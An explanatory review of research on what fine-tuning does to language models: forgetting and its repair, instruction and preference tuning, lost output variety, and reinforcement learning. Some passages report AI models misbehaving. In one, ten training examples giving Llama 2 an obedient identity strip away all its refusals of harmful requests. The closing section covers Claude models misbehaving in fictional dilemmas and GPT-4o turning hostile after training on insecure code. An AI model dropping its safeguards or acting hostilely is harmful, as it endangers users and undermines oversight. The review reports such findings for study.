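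Retraining a model on old examples can be a misleading test of whether it lost an ability, because the retraining may teach the answers again. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent.

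The researchers retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Retraining brought accuracy on the second half back to nearly 100 per cent when the model had been through 150 steps of fine-tuning, and to 96 per cent when it had been through all of them. Retraining on the first half couldn't have restored facts about the second half if they had been erased, so fine-tuning had erased at most a few per cent of them. Freezing the network's lowest layers during fine-tuning kept accuracy on the old questions at 44 per cent, compared with 11 per cent without freezing.

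They found equally fast changes in a real chatbot. Llama 2's chat model resisted 100 per cent of harmful requests before it was trained on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity, and 0 per cent afterwards. Training it on ten examples of refusals then restored the rate to about 99 per cent. This second result is less convincing, because the test contains only harmful requests, so a model that had learned to refuse everything would also pass.

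Some claims that an ability is only harder to reach aren't backed by a recovery test. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) interprets the forgetting of newly taught facts as lost access, mainly because one statement of each fact stays probable, but it doesn't show that the facts can be recovered.

### HyperRepair

In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) restored much of what fine-tuned models had lost without changing the fine-tuned weights. They used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned with LoRA on 12 datasets, and measured general ability with 15 tests. In the main experiment, the repaired models reached 93.4 per cent of the base models' average general score and kept 99.5 per cent of the fine-tuned models' score on the tasks they were fine-tuned for.

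The method has three stages:

1. **Train repairs for nine fine-tuned models.** Each repair is a side network of about 10 million weights, around 0.13 per cent of the main model's size. It reads the frozen model's intermediate values and calculates a correction, c, to the final values before the output layer. The side network learns from general questions with correct answers.
2. **Learn to generate repairs.** A second network, called a hypernetwork, receives a "fingerprint" of each fine-tuned model, which records how its internal values differ from the base model's on 150 general prompts. It learns to produce the weights of a suitable side network from the fingerprint.
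3. **Repair a new model.** For a model fine-tuned on a tenth dataset, the hypernetwork generates a side network from the fingerprint alone. The new model needs no further training.

A gate decides how much of the correction to apply to each prompt x:

h_repaired = h + λ(x) c

Here h is the fine-tuned model's final internal values and λ(x) is a number between 0 and 1. Training pushes λ(x) towards 1 for general prompts and towards 0 for prompts from the fine-tuning task, where the model should keep its new behaviour. With the correction fully on for every prompt, general scores rose further but scores on the fine-tuned tasks fell.

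Before the repair, the fine-tuned models already averaged about 82 per cent of the base models' score on the same tests, so raising this to 93.4 per cent closed a little over 60 per cent of the gap. Some individual scores changed much more than the average. Fine-tuning Qwen to sort voice-assistant commands into seven types reduced its score on competition maths from 39.3 to 0.0, and the repair raised it to 35.8. Llama's score on the same test fell from 19.9 to 0.0, and the repair raised it only to 9.4.

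Recovery with a newly trained part is weaker evidence that an ability survived fine-tuning than recovery with a prompt, because the new part may supply some of the ability. The side networks had learned from correct answers to general questions, and the hypernetwork had learned from those side networks. One Qwen model fine-tuned on DROP averaged 66.7 after repair, compared with 63.3 for the base model, so the repair must have done more than restore what was there before. Using the same side network for every model lowered the average general score by only 2.24 points, so much of the gain didn't depend on what a particular model had lost.

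The maths result is still hard to explain if fine-tuning erased the ability. A side network of 10 million weights is unlikely to solve competition problems by itself, and it works from values the large model calculates. Most of the mathematical ability probably survived fine-tuning, but HyperRepair can't separate what survived from what the repair added.

### How a new output layer can damage features

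The best-developed argument that fine-tuning does real damage concerns models with a new classification head. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared training the whole network with training only the head, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged.

They worked out what happens in a two-layer network with no nonlinear steps. The first layer, a matrix B, turns an input x into features Bx. The head, a vector v, turns the features into a prediction, vᵀBx. If the correct output is y, the squared error is (vᵀBx − y)², and its gradient with respect to B is

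∇_B = 2(vᵀBx − y) v xᵀ

If a direction u is at right angles to every training input x, then xᵀu = 0, and multiplying the gradient by u gives zero. Training therefore never changes Bu, the features for inputs in that direction. It changes the features along the training inputs for as long as the predictions are wrong. With a new head, the predictions are wrong from the start because the head's values are arbitrary.

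For example, suppose each input is a pair of numbers and the network calculates one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂. The correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has produced a perfect feature, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the network only needs a head of v = 2. The new head starts at 0, and the only training example is the input (1, 0) with the correct output 2.

| What the developer trains | v | b₁ | b₂ | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
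|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Head and features together | 1.25 | 1.60 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Head first, then both | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In the second row, v and b₁ grow together until their product is 2. (With very small steps, v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of −1, which determines their final values.) The model now fits the training example, but b₂ hasn't changed, so the head is too small for the input (0, 1). Fine-tuning has distorted a feature that was perfect. If the developer trains the head first, the error is already zero when full fine-tuning begins, so the feature doesn't change.

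Kumar and colleagues proved that in larger linear networks of this kind with good pretrained features, full fine-tuning has some out-of-distribution error at every point in training, so stopping early doesn't eliminate it. They then tested real image classifiers. In one dataset, the training pictures of bears showed black and sloth bears, and the out-of-distribution test used brown and polar bears.

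| What the researchers trained | Average in-distribution accuracy | Average out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training only the head did better than full fine-tuning on 8 of the 10 out-of-distribution datasets. The other two closely resembled the training data, where the theory predicts little harm. The measured changes in the features fit the theory less well. On the animal pictures, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar kinds by an average of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar kinds by 0.0167, so the unfamiliar ones changed nearly as much. In the linear model, features wouldn't have changed at all in directions outside the training data. But training the head first reduced both changes more than tenfold, as the theory predicts.

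A vision model can also perform poorly while its features remain intact. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026) tracked models that match pictures with text. Late in fine-tuning, some became worse at matching pictures of birds to descriptions that left out the species' name. In the case the researchers examined closely, the image features alone still distinguished the species well, so the problem was in connecting pictures to descriptions.

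The argument about a new head applies only partly to current language models, because developers usually keep the original output layer. It does apply to the older method of adding a classification head to BERT or GPT-2. ProMoT, the remedy for mT5's format specialisation, follows the same principle as training the head first, but it trains a soft prompt first instead.

### Mixing the old and new weights

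Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed a repair that needs no training at all. Like Kumar and colleagues, they worked mainly with image models. They average each weight of the original model with the same weight of the fine-tuned one:

θ_mixed = (1 − α) θ_original + α θ_fine-tuned

With α = 0.5, a weight that moved from 0.20 to 0.30 in fine-tuning becomes 0.25. One network started from the other, so averaging them doesn't produce the nonsense that averaging two unrelated networks normally would. Accuracy stayed high along the straight line between the two sets of weights, so a developer can often choose a mixture that keeps most of the new skill and handles unfamiliar inputs better.

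In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) tested this method on language models. They fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct separately on seven tasks each, then ran nine other tests on each of the 14 resulting models. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least 3 points and 55 rose by at least 3. Averaging the weights recovered 76.3 per cent of the losses, and the models kept 97.5 per cent of their scores on the trained tasks.

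The largest loss was in Qwen, whose score on school maths fell from 93.0 to 1.1 per cent after fine-tuning on medical questions. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones recovered 92 per cent of that loss, bringing the score to about 86 per cent. This shows that one set of weights can hold both skills. The ease of the recovery also suggests that fine-tuning changed how the model answered maths questions more than it removed the ability to solve them. It doesn't prove that the fine-tuned model still had that ability, because averaging puts back part of the original weights, which contain it.

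Averaging shrinks every change equally, including useful ones. It kept only 55.8 per cent of the gains that fine-tuning had happened to produce on other tests. Abro and Tahir's method keeps the largest independent parts of the change to each weight matrix and deletes the many small ones, which it treats as noise. This kept 73.1 per cent of those gains. It also recovered 80.9 per cent of the losses, only slightly more than averaging did.

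Averaging weights can also bring back variety. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averaged the weights of an early and a late version of a fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B. On maths problems, the averaged model kept the late version's accuracy on single attempts and more of the early version's variety across repeated attempts.

### Lost access and erosion in the same model

Much of this evidence is consistent with a language model first losing access to its knowledge and later losing the knowledge itself. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, tracked both processes in a transformer trained on invented biographies. They fine-tuned it on new people whose details, such as home towns and employers, came from a different set of possible answers. Its recall of one group of old facts collapsed, then partly recovered as training on the new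 facts continued, even though the old facts never reappeared in training. After that, recall slowly declined.

The researchers split the change in the network's final internal values for each old fact into two parts:

h_after = h_before + shared shift + change specific to the fact

The shared shift favours the new answers whatever the question. Suppose that, for an old question, the network scores the right answer, "Boston", at 8, another old answer, "Denver", at 6, and a new answer, "Lisbon", at 5. A shift that adds 4 to every new answer puts "Lisbon" first with 9. The network still ranks "Boston" above "Denver", so the old fact is intact, and subtracting the shift puts "Boston" first again. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared part from the real network's scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

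The recovery happened because transformers normalise their internal values to a fixed overall size, so a large shared shift leaves less room for what distinguishes one fact from another. The shift helps at first, while the network is learning which kind of answer to give. Once the network has learned the individual new facts, the shift gets in the way, and training reduces it.

The same collapse occurred in OLMo 2 1B, a real pretrained model, with facts it already knew. The old facts partly came back as training continued when the new facts were arbitrary details about invented people, but not when they were the makers of real products. The kind of product helps predict the maker, so the shared shift stayed useful and training never removed it. In both cases, deleting the largest part of the change to each weight matrix brought back most of the old facts, while deleting a random part of the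 same size had no effect.

That edit is nearly the opposite of Abro and Tahir's, which keeps the largest parts and deletes the rest. The experiments differ in what the models learned and how the researchers measured the loss of abilities, so both results may be right. But together the results make it unlikely that the harmful part of a fine-tuning update always has the same form.

A simple correction at the output doesn't bring back everything. In *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, Yang (2026) compared 14 pairs of original and further-trained models with up to 7 billion parameters. Most of the further-trained models had become worse at predicting ordinary web text. For each model, he fitted a fixed bonus or penalty for common tokens and a temperature. This correction should have undone most of the loss if further training had only made certain words too likely everywhere.

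Yang's correction recovered at most 36 per cent of the loss, in a model trained on instructions and preferences. It recovered about 1 per cent in the two Qwen models that had lost the most, both of which had further pretraining on mathematics. But the correction is the same for every prompt, so it can't undo a change in task inference that depends on the prompt. The partial recoveries are also hard to interpret, because the same method recovered 29 per cent of the loss in a small simulated model that Yang had damaged with random noise.

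### When fine-tuning erases an ability

Lost access is the better explanation when a score collapses within a few hundred steps, especially if the training answers share a narrow format or vocabulary. Zheng and colleagues' model lost 90 points in 150 steps but still had nearly all the facts. Lost access probably also explains most of the damage in models that answer every question with a label, since their other abilities had no time to decay and a small correction often restores them.

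Damage becomes more likely as the weights move further. Jain and colleagues mostly used learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than in pretraining, and the old ability was harder to detect in some models trained at the higher of these rates. In Palit and colleagues' experiments, the slow decline continued after the collapse reversed, and subtracting the shared shift didn't stop it. Yang's mathematics models had gone through further pretraining, which usually involves far more text than fine-tuning on one task, so some real erasure wouldn't be surprising.

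The size of the model may matter too. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out that a small model pretrained on a very large dataset may have no room for new information without overwriting old information. In a model with spare capacity, they prevented much of the forgetting by mixing pretraining text into the new data. Text generated by the model itself worked just as well, which helps developers who don't have the pretraining data.

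## Does training on instructions and preferences widen or narrow a model?

Training mT5 on two tasks instead of one reduced the damage to its other abilities, probably because the model had to use the input to identify the task. Instruction tuning extends this idea to many more tasks, and it can improve a model even on tasks absent from the fine-tuning data.

### Tasks left out of training

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, rewrote 62 datasets as instructions, with ten wordings for each. They fine-tuned a Google base model with 137 billion parameters on the mixture and called the result FLAN. Fine-tuning took less than 2 per cent as many steps as pretraining.

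To test FLAN on unfamiliar tasks, its developers sorted the datasets into 12 groups by type of task and left a whole group out of training at a time. FLAN's translation scores, for example, come from a version whose instruction tuning included no translation data. This is stricter than leaving out a single dataset, because a model tuned on one translation dataset has already been trained to translate.

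The table compares FLAN with the base model it came from. FLAN's scores are averages over several wordings of the instruction.

| Task left out of FLAN's training | Base model, no examples | Base model, 5 or 10 examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English (BLEU) | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| English to Romanian (BLEU) | 3.5 | 22.9 | 16.7 |
| Quiz questions (TriviaQA, exact match) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
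| Whether one text implies another (ANLI, first round, accuracy) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |
| Choosing a story's ending (StoryCloze, accuracy) | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 |

On translation from French and the quiz questions, FLAN did about as well without examples as the base model did with them. The base model could evidently already translate from French and answer many of the questions, but it needed examples to show it what to do, whereas after tuning an instruction was enough. On ANLI and StoryCloze, FLAN did better without examples than the base model did with them, so it may have gained more than the ability to recognise the task. But part of that gain could come from the prompts, because FLAN's prompts listed the permitted answers and the base model's followed GPT-3's format.

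With the best wording for each dataset, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3, used zero-shot, on 20 of 25 datasets. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on the same data without instructions, or with only the dataset's name in front of each example, the model did much worse on new tasks, which suggests that the instructions themselves mattered. Adding more groups of tasks generally improved the average score on the groups left out, and the improvement had not levelled off when they had used all the groups.

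FLAN beat the base model on only three of seven tasks that involve common sense or working out what a pronoun refers to. Wei and colleagues suggest that instructions are redundant when the task is to continue a text, which is what pretraining teaches. That could explain a lack of improvement, but not a loss as large as the one on ReCoRD, where the model fills in a name in a news story. FLAN averaged 67.8 per cent on that task, while the base model scored 87.6 per cent with one example.

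Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) found in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* that an instruction can itself lower the score on text-continuation tasks. Their 11-billion-parameter model T0, which later served as the starting point for T-Few, scored 33.7 per cent on HellaSwag with instructions and 57.9 per cent without them. Some apparent losses on these tasks may therefore come from unhelpful prompts.

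Sanh and colleagues left four kinds of task out of training and tested a single model, T0, on all of them. T0 matched or beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets, although GPT-3 is about 16 times larger. T0 also seemed less sensitive than GPT-3 to the wording of prompts. When the researchers gave GPT-3 ten prompts for RTE, it scored 58.8 per cent with one of them, but its median score with the other nine was 53.0 per cent, barely above guessing.

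The two teams got different results with small models. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved performance on new tasks for models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but reduced it for models with 8 billion or fewer. They suggested that learning roughly 40 tasks might use up a small model's capacity, meaning its room to store what it learns, not the set of functions it could compute. But Sanh and colleagues saw improvements even with 3 billion parameters, so 8 billion can't be a general minimum for instruction tuning to help.

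Two differences between the models could explain this. T0's base model had first learned to fill in missing pieces of text, and T0's prompts were more varied. One prompt, for instance, describes the user as an administrator who wants to merge duplicate questions on a website. Sanh and colleagues found that training on more prompts per dataset improved results on new tasks, whereas Wei and colleagues found that adding wordings had almost no effect. Neither team tested the two explanations separately.

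### What "zero-shot" means for a model that has already been fine-tuned

Nearly all commercial chatbots have been trained on instructions and preferences. So have the prompted models in most recent comparisons, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna. GPT-2's zero-shot tests compared a base model with systems trained on the task, but current tests usually compare a model fine-tuned on a very wide range of tasks with one fine-tuned on a single task.

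The gap between prompting and fine-tuning is shrinking partly because of larger models and more pretraining, and partly because the prompted models have also been fine-tuned. In the French test, instruction tuning raised the same base model's zero-shot score from 7.2 to 35.5. OpenAI gave better instruction-following as a reason fewer customers need its fine-tuning service, but developers produce much of that ability by fine-tuning.

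Training on instructions also makes it harder to tell whether a task is new to the model. Sanh and colleagues trained one version of T0 on most of the tasks in SuperGLUE. Testing that version on BoolQ, one of those tasks, with no examples in the prompt would look zero-shot, even though the model had trained on thousands of BoolQ questions. Anyone can check the list of T0's training datasets, but most companies don't publish such a list for their chatbots.

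Broad fine-tuning can also make later training on one task easier. Wei and colleagues trained soft prompts for SuperGLUE tasks on both FLAN and the base model, keeping the models' weights frozen. FLAN's instruction tuning had again left out related tasks. The prompts worked better with FLAN in every setting they tried, often by more than 10 per cent when there were only 32 training examples.

### What preference training cost InstructGPT

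FLAN and T0 learned from datasets that researchers had built for testing. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used requests from OpenAI's customers instead, along with some that contractors wrote. They turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps:

1. **Demonstrations.** Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.
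2. **A model of preferences.** Contractors ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict which answers they would prefer.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The fine-tuned GPT-3 answered about 31,000 prompts, and training made answers with a high predicted rating more probable.

The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers over GPT-3's in 85 per cent of comparisons, and in 71 per cent when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. They even preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, though both were rare in its fine-tuning data. However, it sometimes replied in English to a request in another language.

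Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on the datasets used to train FLAN and T0. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to these models nearly 80 per cent of the time. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent of the customers' requests, while classification and question answering made up only about 18 per cent. FLAN's training data cover many tasks by a researcher's standards, but relatively little of what those customers wanted.

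InstructGPT's training also lowered some benchmark scores, a cost that the researchers called an "alignment tax". They reduced it by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. In simplified form, this version of the training maximises

average reward − β KL(tuned ‖ start) + γ × average log p(pretraining text)

The first term favours highly rated answers. The second penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, the model fine-tuned on demonstrations. The third rewards it for still predicting pretraining text well. The researchers set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. The table lists the largest models' scores, with zero-shot first and few-shot second.

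| Test | GPT-3 | Preference training without pretraining text | Preference training with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that may have no answer (SQuAD 2.0, F1) | 64.3 / 69.8 | 43.7 / 52.0 | 59.9 / 69.9 |
| Counting and arithmetic over a passage (DROP, F1) | 27.5 / 35.3 | 13.1 / 27.8 | 15.2 / 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 / 39.9 | 24.2 / 26.6 | 34.3 / 36.8 |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag, accuracy) | 78.1 / 79.1 | 74.3 / 75.9 | 80.7 / 82.0 |

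When training included no pretraining text, the model lost more than 13 BLEU in translation and about 18 to 21 points on SQuAD. Adding the text recovered most of both losses and raised the HellaSwag score above its original level. The contractors liked the two versions about equally, so adding the text did little harm on the task the researchers cared about.

The DROP scores suggest that part of the remaining loss came from the form of the model's answers. The improved model was still 12 points behind GPT-3 without examples, but only 2 points behind when given four solved passages. Those passages could easily have shown the model that it should answer briefly, which matters because extra words lower F1, but they could hardly have restored a lost ability to count and subtract.

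A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't work as a substitute. Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty's weight, β, to as much as 100 times its usual value on their smallest model, and its SQuAD and DROP scores never fully recovered. Reinforcement learning also did more damage here than the supervised step before it, which had left the largest model's few-shot SQuAD score at 65.9. Chen and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues later found the opposite. The difference may come from the reward, because in most of the later experiments a model could earn the full reward with correct answers it already tended to give, while a model of human preferences keeps rewarding changes in style and content.

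### Why preferred answers become similar answers

The same objective helps explain why preference training reduces variety. Leave out the pretraining term, and suppose training finds the best possible distribution. The probability of an answer y to a prompt x is then proportional to

p_start(y | x) × exp(reward(x, y) / β)

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either of two poems about coffee, and the reward model rates one 0.1 higher. With β = 0.02, training to the optimum would make the higher-rated poem e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as the other. The model would then write it more than 99 per cent of the time, even if most readers would hardly notice the difference. Real training stops well short of this optimum but pushes in the same direction.

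Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT. The models trained with RLHF generalised better to inputs unlike their training data but gave less varied outputs, so a single training method can widen a model in one respect and narrow it in another.

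*Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in the next token from variety in complete outputs, and reports that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently. For example, a model could give several possible next words similar probabilities at many points in a joke and still produce much the same joke each time.

### Random numbers, games and poems

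*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) uses tasks where predictable answers are a disadvantage. It compares the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models to four fine-tuned versions of each. One version had only supervised fine-tuning, and the others were also trained on preferences or rewards.

In the simplest test, each model was asked 1,500 times to pick a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base models' picks were somewhat uneven. The fine-tuned models' picks were at least roughly ten times further from a uniform distribution, by a standard measure. Meta's own chat version, Llama-Instruct, chose 7 most of the time. The base models also chose 7 more often than any other number, so fine-tuning probably exaggerated an existing bias. Adjusting the temperature didn't solve the problem.

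When the fine-tuned models wrote ten random numbers in a row, they avoided repeats. This made their results look better, and it led some of the larger models to use the 11 numbers more evenly than the base model did. But in a truly random sequence of ten, about three of the numbers repeat an earlier one, and only about one sequence in 650 has no repeats. The base models most often produced three repeats, as they should, while every fine-tuned model most often produced none.

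West and Potts then had the models play games against a program that had access to the probability of each possible move. In rock, paper, scissors, the program played whatever beat the model's most probable move. If a model had an 80 per cent chance of playing rock, for example, the program played paper and won 80 per cent of the time. In hide and seek, it searched the place where the model was most likely to hide. The table shows some results for the 70-billion-parameter models.

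| Player | Rock, paper, scissors: won | Rock, paper, scissors: lost | Hide and seek: won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 33.3% | 33.3% | 85.7% |
| Base model | 34.4% | 49.4% | 75.5% |
| Supervised training only | 26.4% | 47.7% | 53.1% |
| Llama-Instruct | 17.0% | 67.1% | 31.0% |

The supervised model did nearly as well as the base model at rock, paper, scissors but much worse at hide and seek. Llama-Instruct did badly at both. The test exaggerates the practical harm, because a real opponent can't read a model's probabilities, and a chatbot that needs a random number can run a line of code. But the results are still strong evidence of lost variety, since the fine-tuned versions mostly couldn't mix their moves the way the base model could.

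The evidence on creativity is weaker. The researchers asked three of the 70-billion-parameter models for four-line poems on everyday subjects. People then compared pairs of poems in contests on four subjects, with five poems from each model. The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests but never the most pleasant one, and it won on overall preference only once. Across the poems, people's preferences barely correlated with originality (−0.08) and correlated moderately with pleasantness (0.34).

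Four contests are too few to rank the models as poets, but the correlations fit the explanation from the reward formula. If raters prefer pleasant poems and don't reward original ones, training on their preferences will make pleasant poems more probable and original ones rarer, even though nobody meant to discourage them.

### Training a model to vary its answers

Fine-tuning can also aim for variety directly. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small model to match the spread of people's answers to survey questions. In one survey, 53.8 per cent of people called education spending a top priority, 34.0 per cent called it important but not a top priority, and the rest ranked it lower. Instead of a single correct answer, the loss uses these shares:

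L = −Σ_y P_people(y) log P_model(y)

This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the survey's. Ordinary fine-tuning on the most popular answer would push that answer's probability towards 100 per cent, but fine-tuning with this loss should stop at 53.8 per cent. On political questions that weren't in the training data, the average distance between the model's and people's answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13. The best single temperature setting reduced it only to 0.17, because temperature can't change which answer is most probable.

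Jo also trained the model on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as what people read besides books, with answers of a word or two. He then asked the model for 100 short stories and 100 jokes. About a third of the stories stopped too early, and more stories than before this training were about a girl in a village. The jokes consistently stopped before the punchline, as in "Why did the scarecrow win an award?" But they were more varied, because the original model had mostly told one type of joke.

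A measure of variety alone would count those unfinished jokes as an improvement. The likely cause is format specialisation, since the training data had taught the model to stop after a few words. The evidence is limited to Jo's own reading of answers from a single billion-parameter model. That model was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't show how the jokes would compare with a base model's.

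Training on the political questions had a different side effect, making the model less accurate on MMLU's exam questions and spreading its probability more evenly over the options. Jo suspects that training on lettered answers confused the model about letters in general. Spreading probability over several options is appropriate for a survey but not for an exam question, which has only one right answer.

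### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

Variety has a clear practical value when someone can check the answers. A program can test whether a piece of code works, so a model that fails nine times and succeeds once is still useful. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then for that problem

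pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the score on a test is the average over its problems.

On a hypothetical test with two problems, a base model solves each 5 per cent of the time. After fine-tuning, it solves the first problem 90 per cent of the time but never solves the second.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

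The fine-tuned model is nine times better for a user who wants one answer, but the base model is better for a user who can take 14 or more attempts and check them. Fine-tuning has made the model much more reliable but reduced the number of problems it can solve.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) found this pattern in real models. The researchers studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer to a problem in mathematics, programming or reasoning about images. Across several model families and training algorithms, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models did better with many. The base models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. The researchers concluded that the trained models' reasoning ability comes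 from the base models and is limited by them.

"Capacity" in their title means the problems a model solves within a certain number of attempts, so the result doesn't cover what the network could compute with other weights. The limit also isn't sharp, because a language model gives every possible text some probability and would eventually write any solution if it had unlimited attempts. The point where the two curves cross therefore depends more on how each model spreads probability than on which solutions it is able to write at all.

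Lucky guesses can also inflate a base model's score at large k. If the answer to a maths problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, 1,000 random guesses have a 63 per cent chance of including it. This is less of a problem in programming, because a model is unlikely to write a working program by luck. The base models' advantage in programming is therefore better evidence than a similar advantage on maths problems with short numerical answers.

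Other researchers dispute the conclusion that reinforcement learning can't go beyond the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) argues that it can if training follows a curriculum, which usually means starting with easier problems. This might work because practice on easier problems can make rewards on hard ones more frequent. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each problem and solves a hard one once in 10,000 attempts. The chance that any of the eight earns a reward is 0.08 per cent, so the model learns almost nothing from that problem. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate on the hard one to 5 per cent, that chance rises to 34 per cent, and training can build on the successes.

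The usual training algorithms may also contribute to the narrowing. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) modifies GRPO, the method used in Chen and colleagues' experiments, to do more than sharpen the distribution a model already has. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) treats the loss of variety as a form of overtraining. If that is right, part of the loss depends on how long developers train, and averaging the weights of an early and a later version of the model can restore some variety.

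These arguments don't undermine the measurements by Yue and colleagues for the methods they tested. But they weaken the claim that reinforcement learning has to stay within the base model's limits, because as a model changes during training, it can learn to solve problems it almost never solved before.

Yue and colleagues found that distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, can add reasoning patterns the base model lacked. This fits the earlier results on forgetting, in which training on answers from another source usually moved a model further from its starting point than reinforcement learning on its own answers did.

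### Teaching a model how to behave

Developers also use fine-tuning to shape how a model behaves, and they need that training to carry over to situations they haven't thought of. In May 2026, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic reported experiments on this in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which the models could misbehave.

Training on cases similar to the test improved the model's score on the test, but not on separate audits of its behaviour. Training the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the test required it to decide what to do itself rather than advise someone else. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

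The direct method's failure resembles that of a classifier that learns a shortcut. If every training case looks like the test, a model can learn to behave well only in such cases, and its test score won't show whether its behaviour has changed more generally. Advice on ethical dilemmas gives reasons that apply to many situations, which may be why training on it improved behaviour in other situations too. But the result with the fictional dilemmas comes from one test, and a near-zero rate of misbehaviour there doesn't show that the model behaves well everywhere.

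Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was later less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, in which one method carried over and another didn't, but it suggests that Anthropic had not made the better method dependable. Unwanted changes can spread much more easily. For example, training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it hostile in conversations unrelated to programming.
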